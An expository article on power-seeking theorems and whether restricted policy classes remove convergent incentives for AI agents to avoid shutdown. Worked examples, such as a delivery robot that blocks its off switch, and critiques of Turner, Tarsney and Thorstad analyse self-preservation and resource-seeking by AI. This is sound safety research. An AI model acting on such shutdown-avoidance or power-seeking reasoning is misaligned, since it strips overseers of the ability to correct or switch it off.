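# Restricted policy classes and convergent incentives to seek power

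## What are a policy class and a convergent incentive?

In artificial intelligence, a policy is a rule that says what an agent does in each situation, and a policy class is the set of policies that a given design or training process can produce. A convergent incentive is a reason, common to most final goals, to pursue an intermediate aim such as staying switched on or gathering resources. Many researchers who worry about losing control of AI expect such incentives to lead agents with quite different goals to seek power, meaning the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Some designs exclude most policies. For example, a chess program can only move pieces, and a question-answering system can only print text. Researchers disagree about whether such limits remove the incentive to seek power or only keep it from affecting the agent's visible behaviour.

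### A delivery robot with an off switch

The question is usually studied in reinforcement learning, in which a system adjusts its behaviour in response to a numerical signal of how well it is doing. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, describes a robot's task as selecting actions over time, with positive rewards for desirable behaviour and negative rewards for the rest. The standard mathematical model, the Markov decision process, consists of states (the situations the agent can be in), actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward.

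In this example, a robot carries parcels down a corridor, one per round, and has an off switch on its back. Each round, there is a one in ten chance that an attendant sets out to switch it off. While the robot is running, it is in one of two states: the corridor is clear, or the attendant is coming. The third state, off, is permanent. The running robot has three actions: deliver a parcel, wait, or shut the corridor door. A delivery earns a reward of 1, and the other actions earn nothing. Shutting the door keeps the attendant out for that round. If the door is open, an approaching attendant reaches the switch at the end of the round, just after any delivery. A discount factor of 0.9 makes a parcel delivered in the next round count nine tenths as much as one delivered now.

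A policy for this robot is a table with two rows, one for each running state. Each row has three possible entries, so there are 3 × 3 = 9 tables, not counting policies that choose actions at random. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, write the full set as Π = A^S, every way of assigning an action to every state. One of the nine tables is "deliver when the corridor is clear, shut the door when the attendant comes". Under this policy the robot delivers in nine rounds out of ten and is never switched off, so its value V satisfies V = 0.9 + 0.9V, which gives V = 9. If the robot always delivers, it gets a reward of 1 in every round but stays on after each round with probability only 0.9, so V = 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × V, or about 5.3. No table has a value above 9. The best policy therefore keeps people away from the off switch, even though the robot gets no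 reward for staying on.

### How a design leaves policies out

Engineers rarely fill in such a table by hand. They use a parameterization, which is a rule for turning adjustable numbers into a policy in the class, and set the numbers by training. The simplest kind, which *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) calls direct, has one number for each pair of state and action, the probability of taking that action in that state, so the robot needs six numbers. Another kind, the softmax parameterization in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025), gives each pair a score, which can be any number, and turns scores into probabilities by dividing exp(score) by the sum of exp(score) over the actions available in that state. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. Either scheme can match every policy exactly or as closely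 as one likes. For problems with too many states to list, a neural network computes the scores from sensor readings, and training adjusts the network's weights. Each setting of the weights gives one policy, and the policies given by all possible settings make up the class.

If the engineers leave out the camera, the two running states look alike to the robot, so it has to act the same way in both. Only three of the nine tables remain: always deliver, always wait, and always shut the door. Always delivering is best, at 5.3. Shutting the door blindly loses a whole parcel and keeps the attendant out only one time in ten, which is worth 0.1 × 0.9 × 5.3, or roughly half a parcel. Shutting it at random doesn't help, for the same reason. *Revisiting Policy Gradients for Restricted Policy Classes* (DeWeese and Qu, 2026) calls this state aggregation: the policy can depend only on an observation, and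 several states share one observation. If the engineers disconnect the door closer instead, 2 × 2 = 4 tables remain, and always delivering is again best. In both cases the robot has a restricted policy class, one that lacks some physically possible policies, and the best policy left lets people switch the robot off.

A system may also fail to follow a policy because training never reaches it. DeWeese and Qu give an example with two states, left and right, and one adjustable number θ, the probability of choosing "right" in either state. Moving between the states costs 2, staying on the left costs 1 per step, and staying on the right is free. Because θ ignores the state, this class has no policy that stays put on both sides, but it does contain the lowest-cost policy, always right (θ = 1). With their discount factor of 0.8 and a start on the left 60 per cent of the time, that policy costs 1.2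 on average, against 5.4 for always left. But gradient descent, which nudges θ in whatever direction lowers the cost, converges to θ = 0 from any starting value below about 0.32. Near θ = 0, the gradient reflects only trajectories with a single step to the right, which costs 2 on the way out and 2 on the way back, so it leaves out the savings from staying on the right.

DeWeese and Qu's remedy is a training method that tries the changed behaviour for k steps in a row, which finds the better policy without adding anything to the class. Someone who observes that a trained system does not seek power would want to know whether the class contains no power-seeking policy or training failed to find one, since a better algorithm may find a policy that training missed.

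### The instrumental convergence thesis

The robot's arithmetic does not depend on parcels. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), published in conference proceedings in 2008, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro claimed more generally that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have drives to improve themselves, to protect their goals from modification, to protect themselves from harm and to acquire resources. By a drive he meant a tendency that is "present unless explicitly counteracted". He gave the example of a chess robot in his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk from March 2008. The robot can't play chess once it is turned off, so by its own scoring any action that lets someone turn it off has very low value. Space, time, energy and matter also help with almost any goal.

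The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the claim in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), and later writers mostly quote his wording. His instrumental convergence thesis holds that attaining certain things would make an agent more likely to reach its goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists self-preservation, goal-content integrity (keeping one's final goals as they are), cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources. He thought "drive" was an unhelpful word because it suggests a felt urge, and people have no urge to file a tax return even though filing one serves most of their ends.

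Bostrom thought that even a small goal could have large consequences. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could keep using spare resources to check that it had made 32, as long as it had no better use for them. But he also thought that an agent with reliable expert advisers may have little use for more intelligence of its own, and that an agent without the technology to turn raw matter into anything useful may find that gathering it is not worth the effort. These conditions matter for restricted systems because how much a resource is worth depends on what its owner can do with it.

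Tarsney (2025) points out in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that most of the items on Bostrom's list are forms of power. An agent that survives, for example, has at least some power to pursue its goals, which it would lose if it died. Tarsney finds some truth in the thesis but doubts that it is very useful for prediction, because ranking an agent's options by power often requires knowing something about its goals. He makes an exception for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power.

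Turner and colleagues defined power numerically. For a given reward function, they take the value of the best policy available from a state. They average this value over many reward functions, correct for the reward of the starting state itself, and call the result the state's power. They then proved theorems about how many reward functions favour power when every policy is available. The best value is a maximum over the set of available policies, Π, so if Π shrinks, that value may fall, perhaps by more in some states than in others.

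### Incentive, ability and disposition

Bostrom's sentence contains an inference from the claim that something would help agents achieve their goals to the claim that they will pursue it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, calls these claims Goal Realization and Goal Pursuit, and argues that the second is much harder to establish. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not necessarily rob a bank tomorrow if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

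A system has an incentive to seek power if power would serve its objective, the ability if it can get power, and the disposition if it tries to get it. Thorstad at the bank has the incentive and is assumed to have the ability, but he lacks the disposition.

An incentive, an ability and a disposition can also each occur alone. The delivery robot with no camera and no door closer has only an incentive. Shutting the door at the right time would raise its reward from 5.3 to 9, but it cannot shut the door and never tries. A fully equipped robot whose reward counts only the current round has only an ability. It could keep the attendant out, but it would earn 0 by doing so and 1 by delivering, so it delivers. A robot would have only a disposition if it had learned to shut the door on attendants but now worked in a building where the door is jammed open and the only visitor comes to change its battery.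 It would still go to the door every time, with no effect and no benefit.

Experiments have produced something close to the last case. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes one by Langosco and colleagues in which an agent was rewarded for opening boxes and needed one key per box. Boxes outnumbered keys in training. When the experimenters made keys outnumber boxes, the agent kept collecting keys very competently, though it had no use for most of them. A restriction that removes the incentive to gather a resource may therefore leave in place a habit of gathering it that training has already formed.

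An incentive can exist without being strong enough to change a decision. Joe Carlsmith, in an essay from the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, complains that writers too often stop at "some incentive". His example is an employee who could try to steal $10 million by hacking the payment system, with a 50% chance of success and a life on the run afterwards. Whether the attempt is rational depends on how much she wants the money in those circumstances (M), how much she minds the lying and stealing (L), how bad it would be to fail (F), and how content she is with her job (J). Carlsmith uses words and diagrams, but the condition can be written roughly as a formula. If the probability of success is p, she tries only if p(M − L) − (1 − p)F is greater than J. Convergence arguments mostly concern M. Restrictions on an AI system can also affect the other terms, for instance by lowering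 p, or can remove the option altogether.

Carlsmith also sets conditions that must be met before any such weighing. The system has to make plans and act on them, some of its plans have to involve seeking power, and it has to care about consequences far enough ahead for the power to be useful. An agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task may have no time to hack into extra computers, even if they would help.

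### The restrictions, and what people expect of them

Designers can shrink a policy class, or make a system search it less thoroughly, in several ways. For the delivery robot these would be:

- Few parameters: the robot's rule has so few adjustable numbers that it cannot treat a clear corridor and an approaching attendant differently.
- Fewer actions: the engineers disconnect the door closer.
- Answers only: the machine recommends a route and a person pushes the cart, an arrangement whose defenders call it tool AI.
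- Shallow search or a short horizon: the robot looks only a step or two ahead, or counts only the parcels of the current round.
- Weaker optimisation: the robot settles for a policy that delivers enough parcels instead of looking for the one that delivers most.

The hope behind all of them is that a system that cannot express power-seeking will not need to have it removed. *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (Responsible Intelligent Systems, 2018), a post on the blog of a research project at Utrecht University, gives the purest version of this argument. A chess program searches for good moves in a space of moves that people have defined, and its goal has no meaning outside that space. More computing power makes it better at chess, but stealing hardware and guarding a power cable are never among its options, because neither is a chess move. Nobody has to discover the program's real goal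 or train it to have a different one. The post grants that this no longer holds if someone widens the space, and gives the example of a military drone that has also learned chess, which might well shoot its opponent.

Omohundro, by contrast, argued in a 2008 talk that an intelligent system will treat any barrier to changing its own code as a problem to solve if the change would serve its goals. If it is forbidden to edit its code, it might build a second agent to run the improved version, or add a layer of software on top of itself and edit that.

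The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Omohundro's system still has policies that get around the barrier, but the chess program has none. The effect of a restriction therefore depends largely on whether it removes every route to an outcome or only the one its designers had in mind. If the robot has lost its door closer but can still leave a heavy parcel against the door, its policy class still contains a policy that keeps the attendant out, whatever the engineers call the action.

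The second part of the fear is that even a restriction with no gaps may not last. The owner of the robot without a camera might fit one for a harmless reason, such as avoiding collisions. All nine tables would then be available again. The reward had always given the robot a reason to stay on, so further training on the same reward would favour the table that shuts the door.

Carlsmith's position lies between the two. He thinks people can probably get a lot of useful intellectual work out of AI systems that don't plan coherently or that look only a short way ahead, and he sees no strong commercial case for systems with unbounded horizons. But he expects developers to keep loosening the limits on planning, because customers will pay for systems that can carry out a week-long coding project or help a company grow over five years.

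## Why would most goals favour power when every policy is available?

Turner and colleagues studied the unrestricted case, in which an agent may follow any stationary deterministic policy, meaning any table like the delivery robot's. They proved that in worlds with a certain kind of symmetry, the agent does best under most reward functions by keeping its options open. The proof works by counting reward functions, so its strength depends on exactly what it counts.

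### Putting a number on power

Turner and colleagues illustrate their definition with a small world. From the starting state, the agent can enter a dead end, where it stays for ever, or go into a room on the left or on the right. Each room has an upper and a lower place. In the right room, the agent can stay in either place or move between them. In the left room, it can stay only in the lower place, and if it moves to the upper one, it has to move straight back.

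The formula for the power of a state s is

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here γ is the discount factor, R(s) the reward for being in s, V* the best achievable value from s, and E the average over reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and its choices cannot affect that reward. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the discounted sum of future rewards into an average per step, so that power does not grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

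Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly from between 0 and 1. In the dead end, every policy earns the same reward at every step, and this reward averages 1/2. In the right-hand room, the agent can settle in whichever place has the higher reward, and the higher of two such rewards averages 2/3. In the lower place of the left-hand room, power is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), or about 0.59 when γ is 0.9. This is less than 2/3 because the agent can collect the upper place's reward only every other step.

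These figures depend on which reward functions are averaged. If the only one included rewards being in the dead end and nowhere else, the dead end has the most power. Turner and colleagues therefore needed a sense in which the right-hand room usually has more power, whatever distribution of rewards one starts from.

### One way to die and two ways to survive

Their solution is to count goals in groups called orbits. An orbit consists of all the versions of a goal that one can make by swapping which outcomes get which values. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, explain the idea with a simplified position from the video game Pac-Man. A ghost stands to the left of the player. If he goes left he dies, and if he goes right he can finish the game at a cherry or at an apple. A goal that gives these three outcomes the values 10, 5 and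 0 has six versions:

| Death | Cherry | Apple | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Death |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Death |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |

Death is best in the first row. Swapping the values of death and the cherry gives the second row, and swapping those of death and the apple gives the third. The same two swaps turn the fourth row, where death is also best, into the fifth and sixth. So for each version of the goal that favours death, two favour survival, which means four of the six favour survival. This count is the same for any three different values and doesn't depend on Pac-Man's normal scoring.

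Turner and colleagues proved a general form of this for their agents. Suppose the futures the agent can reach after one action include a relabelled copy of those it can reach after another, and it can reach these futures only through those two actions. Then in every orbit, at least as many goals favour the first action as favour the second.

Irregular worlds rarely contain exact copies of this kind. A second theorem needs less symmetry, but it covers only agents that maximise their average reward over unlimited time. Rewards collected along the way don't affect that average, so only the states or cycles of states where the agent ends up for good matter. Being switched off is one such state, but there are usually many others that an agent can reach only if it stays on, so avoiding shutdown is best for most goals. The agent may still pass through places where it could stop. For example, a robot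 may well cross the middle of a room, though few goals would have it stay there for ever.

The definition of power, as an average of best achievable values, does not guarantee that most goals favour the action leading to more power. Turner and colleagues give a counterexample. One action leads to a state with a power of 3/4, from which the agent can reach three final outcomes. Another leads to a state with a power of 2/3, from which it can reach only two of the three. With random rewards, the second action is still better two times out of three, because the best outcome is usually one of those two, and going through the more powerful state is then a detour.

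### Retargetability and the counting proof

Trained systems seldom find the best policy, and Turner and Tadepalli showed that the argument does not need them to. They consider any decision procedure that takes in a parameter θ, such as a reward function, and then selects outcomes with certain probabilities. Let A be a set of outcomes, such as death, and B a larger set, such as the two ways of surviving. A procedure is retargetable from A to B if changing θ redirects it from A to B. It is n-fold retargetable if, for each orbit, there are n permutations (fixed ways of swapping the values in θ) that meet three conditions whenever θ makes the procedure more likely to select A than B:

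1. Each permutation turns θ into a version that makes the procedure more likely to select B than A.
2. Each version produced in this way is an allowed parameter.
3. Two different permutations never produce the same version, even if they start from different values of θ.

Turner and Tadepalli prove that every orbit then contains at least n times as many versions leading to B as to A. If m versions in an orbit lead to A, applying the first permutation to them gives a batch of m different versions, because a permutation never turns two different versions into the same one. The first two conditions ensure that all of these are allowed and lead to B. The other permutations give n − 1 more such batches. The third condition ensures that no version appears in two batches, so at least n × m versions lead to B.

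So B is at least as likely as A for at least n/(n + 1) of the orbit. In the Pac-Man case, n and m are both 2, so at least four of the six versions lead to survival. If going right led to 500 times as many outcomes as going left, that fraction would be at least 500/501.

The proof does not require the procedure to maximise anything. An agent that always picks the outcome with the lowest value also survives under four of the six versions. In another of Turner and Tadepalli's examples, the procedure takes a whole number from 1 to 6 and chooses death only if the number is 1. This procedure is five-fold retargetable, even though the number is not a goal. They prove the same tendency for every procedure whose choice depends only on the expected utilities of its options, including agents that settle for a good enough option.

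The theorem doesn't cover a "stubborn" procedure, Turner and Tadepalli's term for one that always makes the same choice. If Pac-Man goes left whatever θ is, all six versions lead to death. No permutation turns any of them into one that leads to survival, so the procedure fails the first condition even for n = 1.

Training methods can also fail the condition because they are not capable enough. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player starts in a room full of traps and has to leave it to find most of the treasure. An agent that maximises the reward attached to whatever is on the screen after 1,000 steps is n-fold retargetable towards leaving the room. Here n is the number of possible screens that require leaving divided by the number that do not, rounded down. It is large because leaving opens up many more combinations of rooms, points and items. But the learning algorithm DQN explores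 too poorly to get out of the first room, so changing the rewards attached to items cannot send it elsewhere. The later algorithm Go-Explore searches far more widely, and Turner and Tadepalli expect it to be highly retargetable. They speculate that better training methods are more retargetable in general, and that today's agents do not resist being switched off because they cannot learn such complicated behaviour. If so, the incentive to seek power remains even though these agents cannot act on it.

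In the same game, the theorem's prediction depends on what the parameter θ assigns values to. The player has five possible first moves. Suppose he will die unless he climbs down the ladder. If θ assigns values to the moves themselves, then for most versions of θ, a procedure that picks the highest-valued move will pick one of the other four, and the player will die. If θ assigns values to later outcomes, then for most versions it is best to climb down and live. The theorem applies in both cases but gives opposite predictions, so one has to know what a system's goals are about before applying the theorem to it.

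### How far power can predict behaviour

None of the main objections shows a mistake in these proofs. The one most relevant to the mathematics comes from Tarsney, who proved a limit on all results of this kind. He uses decision trees with values on the final outcomes, because the earlier theorems on optimal policies assume rewards that add up over time. Each position in a tree gives an agent access to a set of lotteries, which assign probabilities to the possible outcomes. If one position offers every lottery that another offers and some more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. Survival roughly fits this description, since a living agent can usually do nothing and so bring about whatever would have followed its death.

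Most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proved that no ranking of all such positions by power can be used to predict which of any two an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose. His example has three outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out one outcome, which leaves the other two with a probability of 1/2 each. In the second, it can raise one outcome to a probability of 3/5, which leaves 1/5 for each of the others. An agent that values the outcomes at 1, 1 and 0 can expect 1 from the first position and 4/5 from the second. An agent that values them at 1, 0 and 0 can expect 1/2 and 3/5. These figures stay the same whichever outcome gets which value. Agents with any version of the first goal therefore do better in the first position, and those with any version of the second goal do better in the second, so counting within orbits gives no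 general answer.

Tarsney makes an exception for absolute power. An agent that could bring about any outcome with certainty would be at least as well off as in any other position, whatever its goal, and near-absolute power is almost as attractive. An AI among many rivals has little chance of gaining either, and seeking power is risky and may require giving up other things it wants.

### From staying on to taking over

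In his doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) predicted that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. The theorems do not establish this. Turner and colleagues had only conjectured that agents with γ close to 1 tend to gather resources at the expense of others, and said they did not yet understand when power-seeking disempowers anyone else.

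Thorstad makes this gap his first objection. The argument for catastrophe depends on a premise he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain things to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. A proof that agents avoid being switched off helps to explain why an AI already trying to disempower people would be hard to stop, but it does not establish this premise. Power in the formal sense is also only the ability to achieve one's goals, and an agent might want that ability for a goal such as saving the whales.

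In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory to test the convergence thesis. He finds that even agents with randomly selected desires would be biased towards some kinds of choice, such as those that leave less to chance or preserve their desires. According to Tarsney, he does not count power-seeking among these biases. Thorstad reports that Gallow does find some tendency to preserve options, but argues that disempowering people might close options off, because it would leave the agent with fewer others to interact with. Gallow also warns that if power means the ability to pursue one's ends without cost, it is useful by definition and the thesis becomes uninteresting. Turner and colleagues' detour example shows that their theorems avoid this problem.

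One agent can gain power without another losing it. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each willing to go along with any topping another suggests. Each has absolute power over the order, and nobody has lost any. He thinks power becomes at least partly a contest once agents want different things and will not give way. That condition holds when an operator wants to switch off an AI whose goal requires it to keep running, so little further argument is needed to get from power to conflict in this case. Concluding that the AI would take over the world requires much more argument, including further premises about what the AI wants and what it could get away with.

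### Which goals and outcomes should one count?

Thorstad's second objection concerns the outcomes. He replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of states called Dreamland. An agent in Dreamland can move freely between these states but can never leave, and each state stands for something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most goals favour entering it. If that prediction is sound, designers could make AI systems harmless by offering them Dreamland. If it is unsound, presumably because a clever agent would regard all these states as much the same, then we can learn little about shutdown from the number of states either.

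The second possibility is more plausible, and it leaves the proof intact. Few goals value all the states of Dreamland equally, so an agent with such a goal is consistent with a theorem about most members of each orbit. A defender could reply that goals often track differences between the things an agent can do while it is running, such as how many parcels it delivers, but not differences between the states of Dreamland. This reply is reasonable, but it relies on a view about which goals AI systems are likely to have, and the counting argument was supposed to work without one.

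His third objection is that permuting an agent's goal tells us little about the agent. Suppose someone values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two values gives a goal that favours robbery, but that doesn't mean the person could easily have had that goal. If they could also blackmail or murder her, many more permutations would favour crime, but the person would be hardly any more likely to commit one. Similarly, training may make some versions of an AI's goal far more likely than others. Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this objection, noting that they count every member of an orbit equally, although some may be more likely in practice, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

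Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, had already tried to include training in the argument. They count only goals in the "training-compatible goal set", the set of all reward functions for which the agent's behaviour during training is optimal. Their example is the video game CoinRun, where the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so "get the coin" and "reach the end" fitted the agent's behaviour equally well. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

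They then suppose that a trained agent faces a new situation in which it can shut down or carry on. During training, the agent never visited the shutdown state or any state it can reach from the new situation. Swapping the rewards of these states therefore doesn't change how well the agent did in training, and the resulting goal is still in the set. This satisfies Turner and Tadepalli's second condition.

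For the first condition, Krakovna and Kramar use the fact that the shutdown state gives its reward only once, whereas the agent can visit some other states repeatedly. Let a be the reward for shutting down, b the reward of one of these other states, and V the discounted number of times the agent can visit that state, where V is greater than 1. If shutting down is optimal, a must be at least V × b, so a is greater than b. If the two rewards are swapped, carrying on earns at least V × a, which is more than the b earned by shutting down, so the agent carries on. Each such state allows a different swap, so if there are n of them, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown. When γ is 0.9, any state in which the agent can remain counts towards n if the agent can be sure of reaching it within 22 steps. With nine such states, the share is at least 90 per cent.

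This answers one form of Thorstad's objection. Training does not fully determine a goal, because it cannot reward or penalise what never happens in it. The proof does not answer another form of the objection, that training shapes how a system extends its goal to new cases. Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns a goal picked at random from the compatible set. The CoinRun agent's mistake does not look like a random pick, because the agent kept doing something simple that had always worked in training.

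The paper also lists its other assumptions: the agent learns a goal at all, there are finitely many states and actions, no reward is negative, the discount factor is high, and the agent cannot get from the new situation back to any state it knew in training. The last assumption would often fail. When the delivery robot from the corridor first faces an off switch, for example, it could walk away and go back to delivering parcels where it was trained, so the proof does not cover it. But if the robot has learned to value deliveries, it has a reason to stay on regardless of how many other goals would favour doing so.

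## When does the tendency survive a restriction on policies?

The theorems on power-seeking apply to an agent that can follow any policy. Each policy has an outcome lottery, the probabilities of the possible outcomes under that policy, and an agent that maximises expected value picks a policy with the best lottery available. A design that excludes some policies can remove lotteries but cannot add any. Whatever the goal, the best expected value available from a state therefore falls or stays the same, and so does the state's power as Turner and colleagues define it.

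However, a restriction can change how states rank by power. In their small world with two rooms and a dead end, the right-hand room has the most power, 2/3 against about 0.59 for the lower place on the left. If a design leaves out every policy that stays put in the right-hand room, an agent there has to keep moving between the two places and can't settle in the better one, so the room's power drops to 1/2. The left-hand room, where nothing has changed, then has the most power.

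### The condition on the remaining lotteries

Let B be the set of lotteries that require power, such as staying switched on, and A the set of those that do not. Turner and Tadepalli give a condition on A and B under which most goals favour B. It carries over to a restricted class if A and B contain only the lotteries of the policies that remain. There must be n ways of swapping outcomes (each may exchange several pairs at once) such that:

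1. Each swap turns the lotteries in A into lotteries in B, so that B contains a copy of A.
2. Each swap leaves the copies made by the other swaps as they were.
3. Applying a swap to a goal that favours A always gives a goal that the agent might have.

A maximising agent is then n-fold retargetable from A to B, so in every orbit at least n times as many allowed goals favour B as favour A. Each swap gives a different goal, because each makes a different copy of A the most valuable.

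Turner and Tadepalli also require each swap to map the agent's whole set of options onto itself, and their proof for other decision procedures uses this requirement. A restriction can violate it by removing a single option that a swap needs. If any part of the condition fails, the theorem does not apply, and one has to compare the lotteries directly.

### How many outcomes would a designer have to remove?

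Suppose an agent can either shut down, which has one outcome, or stay on and bring about any one of k other outcomes with certainty. If the outcomes have independent random values from the same continuous distribution, each of the k + 1 is equally likely to be the best. Staying on is therefore best with probability k/(k + 1).

The probability that staying on is best is 0.9990 with 1,000 outcomes and 0.9980 with 500. Removing half the outcomes therefore raises the chance that shutdown is best only from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 500. A designer would have to remove all but eight of the 1,000 outcomes to bring the probability that staying on is best below 90 per cent, and all but one to bring it down to one half.

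The delivery robot shows how little the number of policies can matter. Suppose its goal depends only on what happens in the long run. Three of its nine tables keep it on forever. In all three, the robot shuts the door when the attendant comes; they differ only in whether it delivers, waits or shuts the door while the corridor is clear. The other six tables all end with the robot off, so there are four long-run outcomes. If these outcomes have independent random values, staying on is best with probability 3/4, even though only a third of the tables keep the robot on.

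Without the camera, three policies remain, and one of them, always shutting the door, keeps the robot on, so the probability is 1/2. Without the door closer, four policies remain, but none keeps the robot on, so the probability is 0. Only disconnecting the door closer makes it impossible for the robot to stay on, even though it removes fewer policies than taking away the camera.

A restriction can remove some lotteries without changing how likely an agent is to choose each option. In one of Tarsney's examples, going up gives three outcomes probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down offers a choice between two lotteries, one with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and the other with 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. An agent goes up if it prefers the first outcome to the second, and down if it prefers the second to the first. An agent with random goals is therefore equally likely to go up or down, and removing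 either one of the two lotteries reached by going down doesn't change this.

Removing options can even strengthen the tendency to stay on. Suppose an agent can stay active in nine ways or enter any of 91 harmless states in Thorstad's Dreamland, the network of states that replaces shutdown. If all 100 options have independent random values, staying active is best with probability 9 per cent. If a restriction removes all but one of the Dreamland states, the probability rises to 90 per cent.

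### Restrictions that make an agent less reliable

So far, we have assumed that an agent that stays on can get exactly the outcome it wants. A restriction may leave every outcome possible but make the agent worse at reaching the one it prefers. For example, a robot with a cheaper label reader might take three parcels in ten to the wrong depot.

Suppose shutting down gives outcome 1 for certain. An agent that stays on can choose between outcomes 2 and 3, but gets the one it chooses only 70 per cent of the time and the other one 30 per cent of the time. Its menu still has two lotteries that require staying on and only one that does not. But no swap of outcomes turns a certainty into a 70–30 gamble, so B contains no copy of A. For a goal with the values 10, 8 and 0, the six versions come out as follows:

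| Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 | Value of shutting down | Best value of staying on | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 0 | 10 | 5.6 | Shut down |
| 10 | 0 | 8 | 10 | 5.6 | Shut down |
| 8 | 10 | 0 | 8 | 7 | Shut down |
| 8 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 7 | Shut down |
| 0 | 10 | 8 | 0 | 9.4 | Stay on |
| 0 | 8 | 10 | 0 | 9.4 | Stay on |

Shutdown is best in four of the six versions. If the agent could reach outcomes 2 and 3 with certainty, shutdown would be best in only two. But with the values 10, 5 and 0, shutdown is best in two versions either way, because a 70 per cent chance of 10 is worth more than a certain 5.

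Tarsney's distinction between agents that are easy to please and agents that are hard to please explains the difference. An agent that is easy to please finds most outcomes nearly as good as the best, so it mainly wants to avoid the few bad ones. An agent that is hard to please finds most outcomes poor, so it wants better odds of getting one of the few good ones. Unreliable control is of little use to the easily pleased agent if it can get a guaranteed 8 by shutting down.

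One can combine the number of outcomes with the agent's reliability in a single formula. Suppose all values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. An agent that stays on can give its favourite of k outcomes a probability of p, which is at least 1/k, and the rest of the probability is spread evenly over the others. Because the value of shutting down is uniform, the chance that it is lower than the value of staying on equals the average value of staying on. The best of k values averages k/(k + 1), and the others average half as much. Staying on is therefore best with probability

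k/(k + 1) × (1 + p)/2

| Outcomes available by staying on (k) | p = 1 | p = 0.7 | p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 84.9% | 74.9% |
| 500 | 99.8% | 84.8% | 74.9% |
| 10 | 90.9% | 77.3% | 68.2% |
| 2 | 66.7% | 56.7% | 50.0% |

The kind of restriction matters much more than its size. For an agent with 1,000 outcomes, a drop in reliability from 100 to 70 per cent has about the same effect as leaving it only five or six outcomes. Halving the number of outcomes has almost no effect.

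A very narrow range of options can also be enough to make every agent prefer to survive. Tarsney proved that this happens when the lotteries available to a surviving agent surround the one that would follow its death. Suppose each outcome has some chance of occurring after the agent's death, and a surviving agent can move up to one percentage point of probability from any outcomes to any others. Unless the agent values all outcomes equally, it does better by surviving and moving some probability from a worse outcome to a better one.

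Tarsney adds that such an agent would accept some loss or risk to keep its position. In this example, however, staying on gains it at most 1 per cent of the difference in value between its best and worst outcomes, so a modest loss would make it prefer shutdown. A restriction can thus leave the incentive in place for every goal but make it too weak to affect most decisions.

### Goals that people would actually write

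The counting argument assumes that swapping the values of states always gives another goal the agent might have. Turner has conceded that this is a limitation, because people tend to write goals that are natural in some sense. A goal for the delivery robot would depend on a few measurable things, such as parcels delivered and battery charge used. Shuffling the values of all the robot's possible states hardly ever produces such a goal.

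Natural goals may still have enough symmetry for the argument to work. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, Turner and Tadepalli consider rewards that depend only on the items the player holds at the end, with a positive weight for each kind of item, such as keys and swords. They suppose that a training algorithm can explore the first room and three rooms to its right. The first room contains a key, but the player has to leave it to get a sword. If training produces a player that stays, the key must have a higher weight than the sword. Swapping the two weights gives another goal of the same kind, and a player trained on that goal leaves the room.

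This does not work if shutdown differs from every alternative in a way that exchanging weights cannot undo. Suppose the robot's goal is a weighted sum of three features. When it is off, it scores 0 on all three, and when it is running, it can score 1 on any one of them. Exchanging features never turns three zeros into a list containing a 1, so the condition fails. If all three weights are negative, every version of the goal favours shutdown, and if at least one is positive, every version favours staying on. Which case is more common depends on how likely negative weights are. If each weight is independently as likely to be negative as positive, staying on is best with probability 7/8. If the robot is restricted to affecting only one feature, the probability is 1/2.

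Leaving out unnatural goals can change the result in either direction. If designers reward only what a running robot does, no allowed goal favours shutdown, and the tendency to stay on is stronger than the theorem guarantees. If they always penalise blocking the off switch, a swap may move the penalty to an outcome where no designer would put it. The theorem then does not apply, but a robot that has learned the intended goal will let people switch it off if the penalty is large enough.

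Thorstad draws a similar lesson from his objections to the theorems. He thinks arguments about power-seeking may need technical assumptions about a system's architecture, how it learns, and what it learns from. The examples above support him on architecture, since the same random goals lead to very different results depending on what the design lets the agent do.

### Does a safe agent stay safe when its environment changes?

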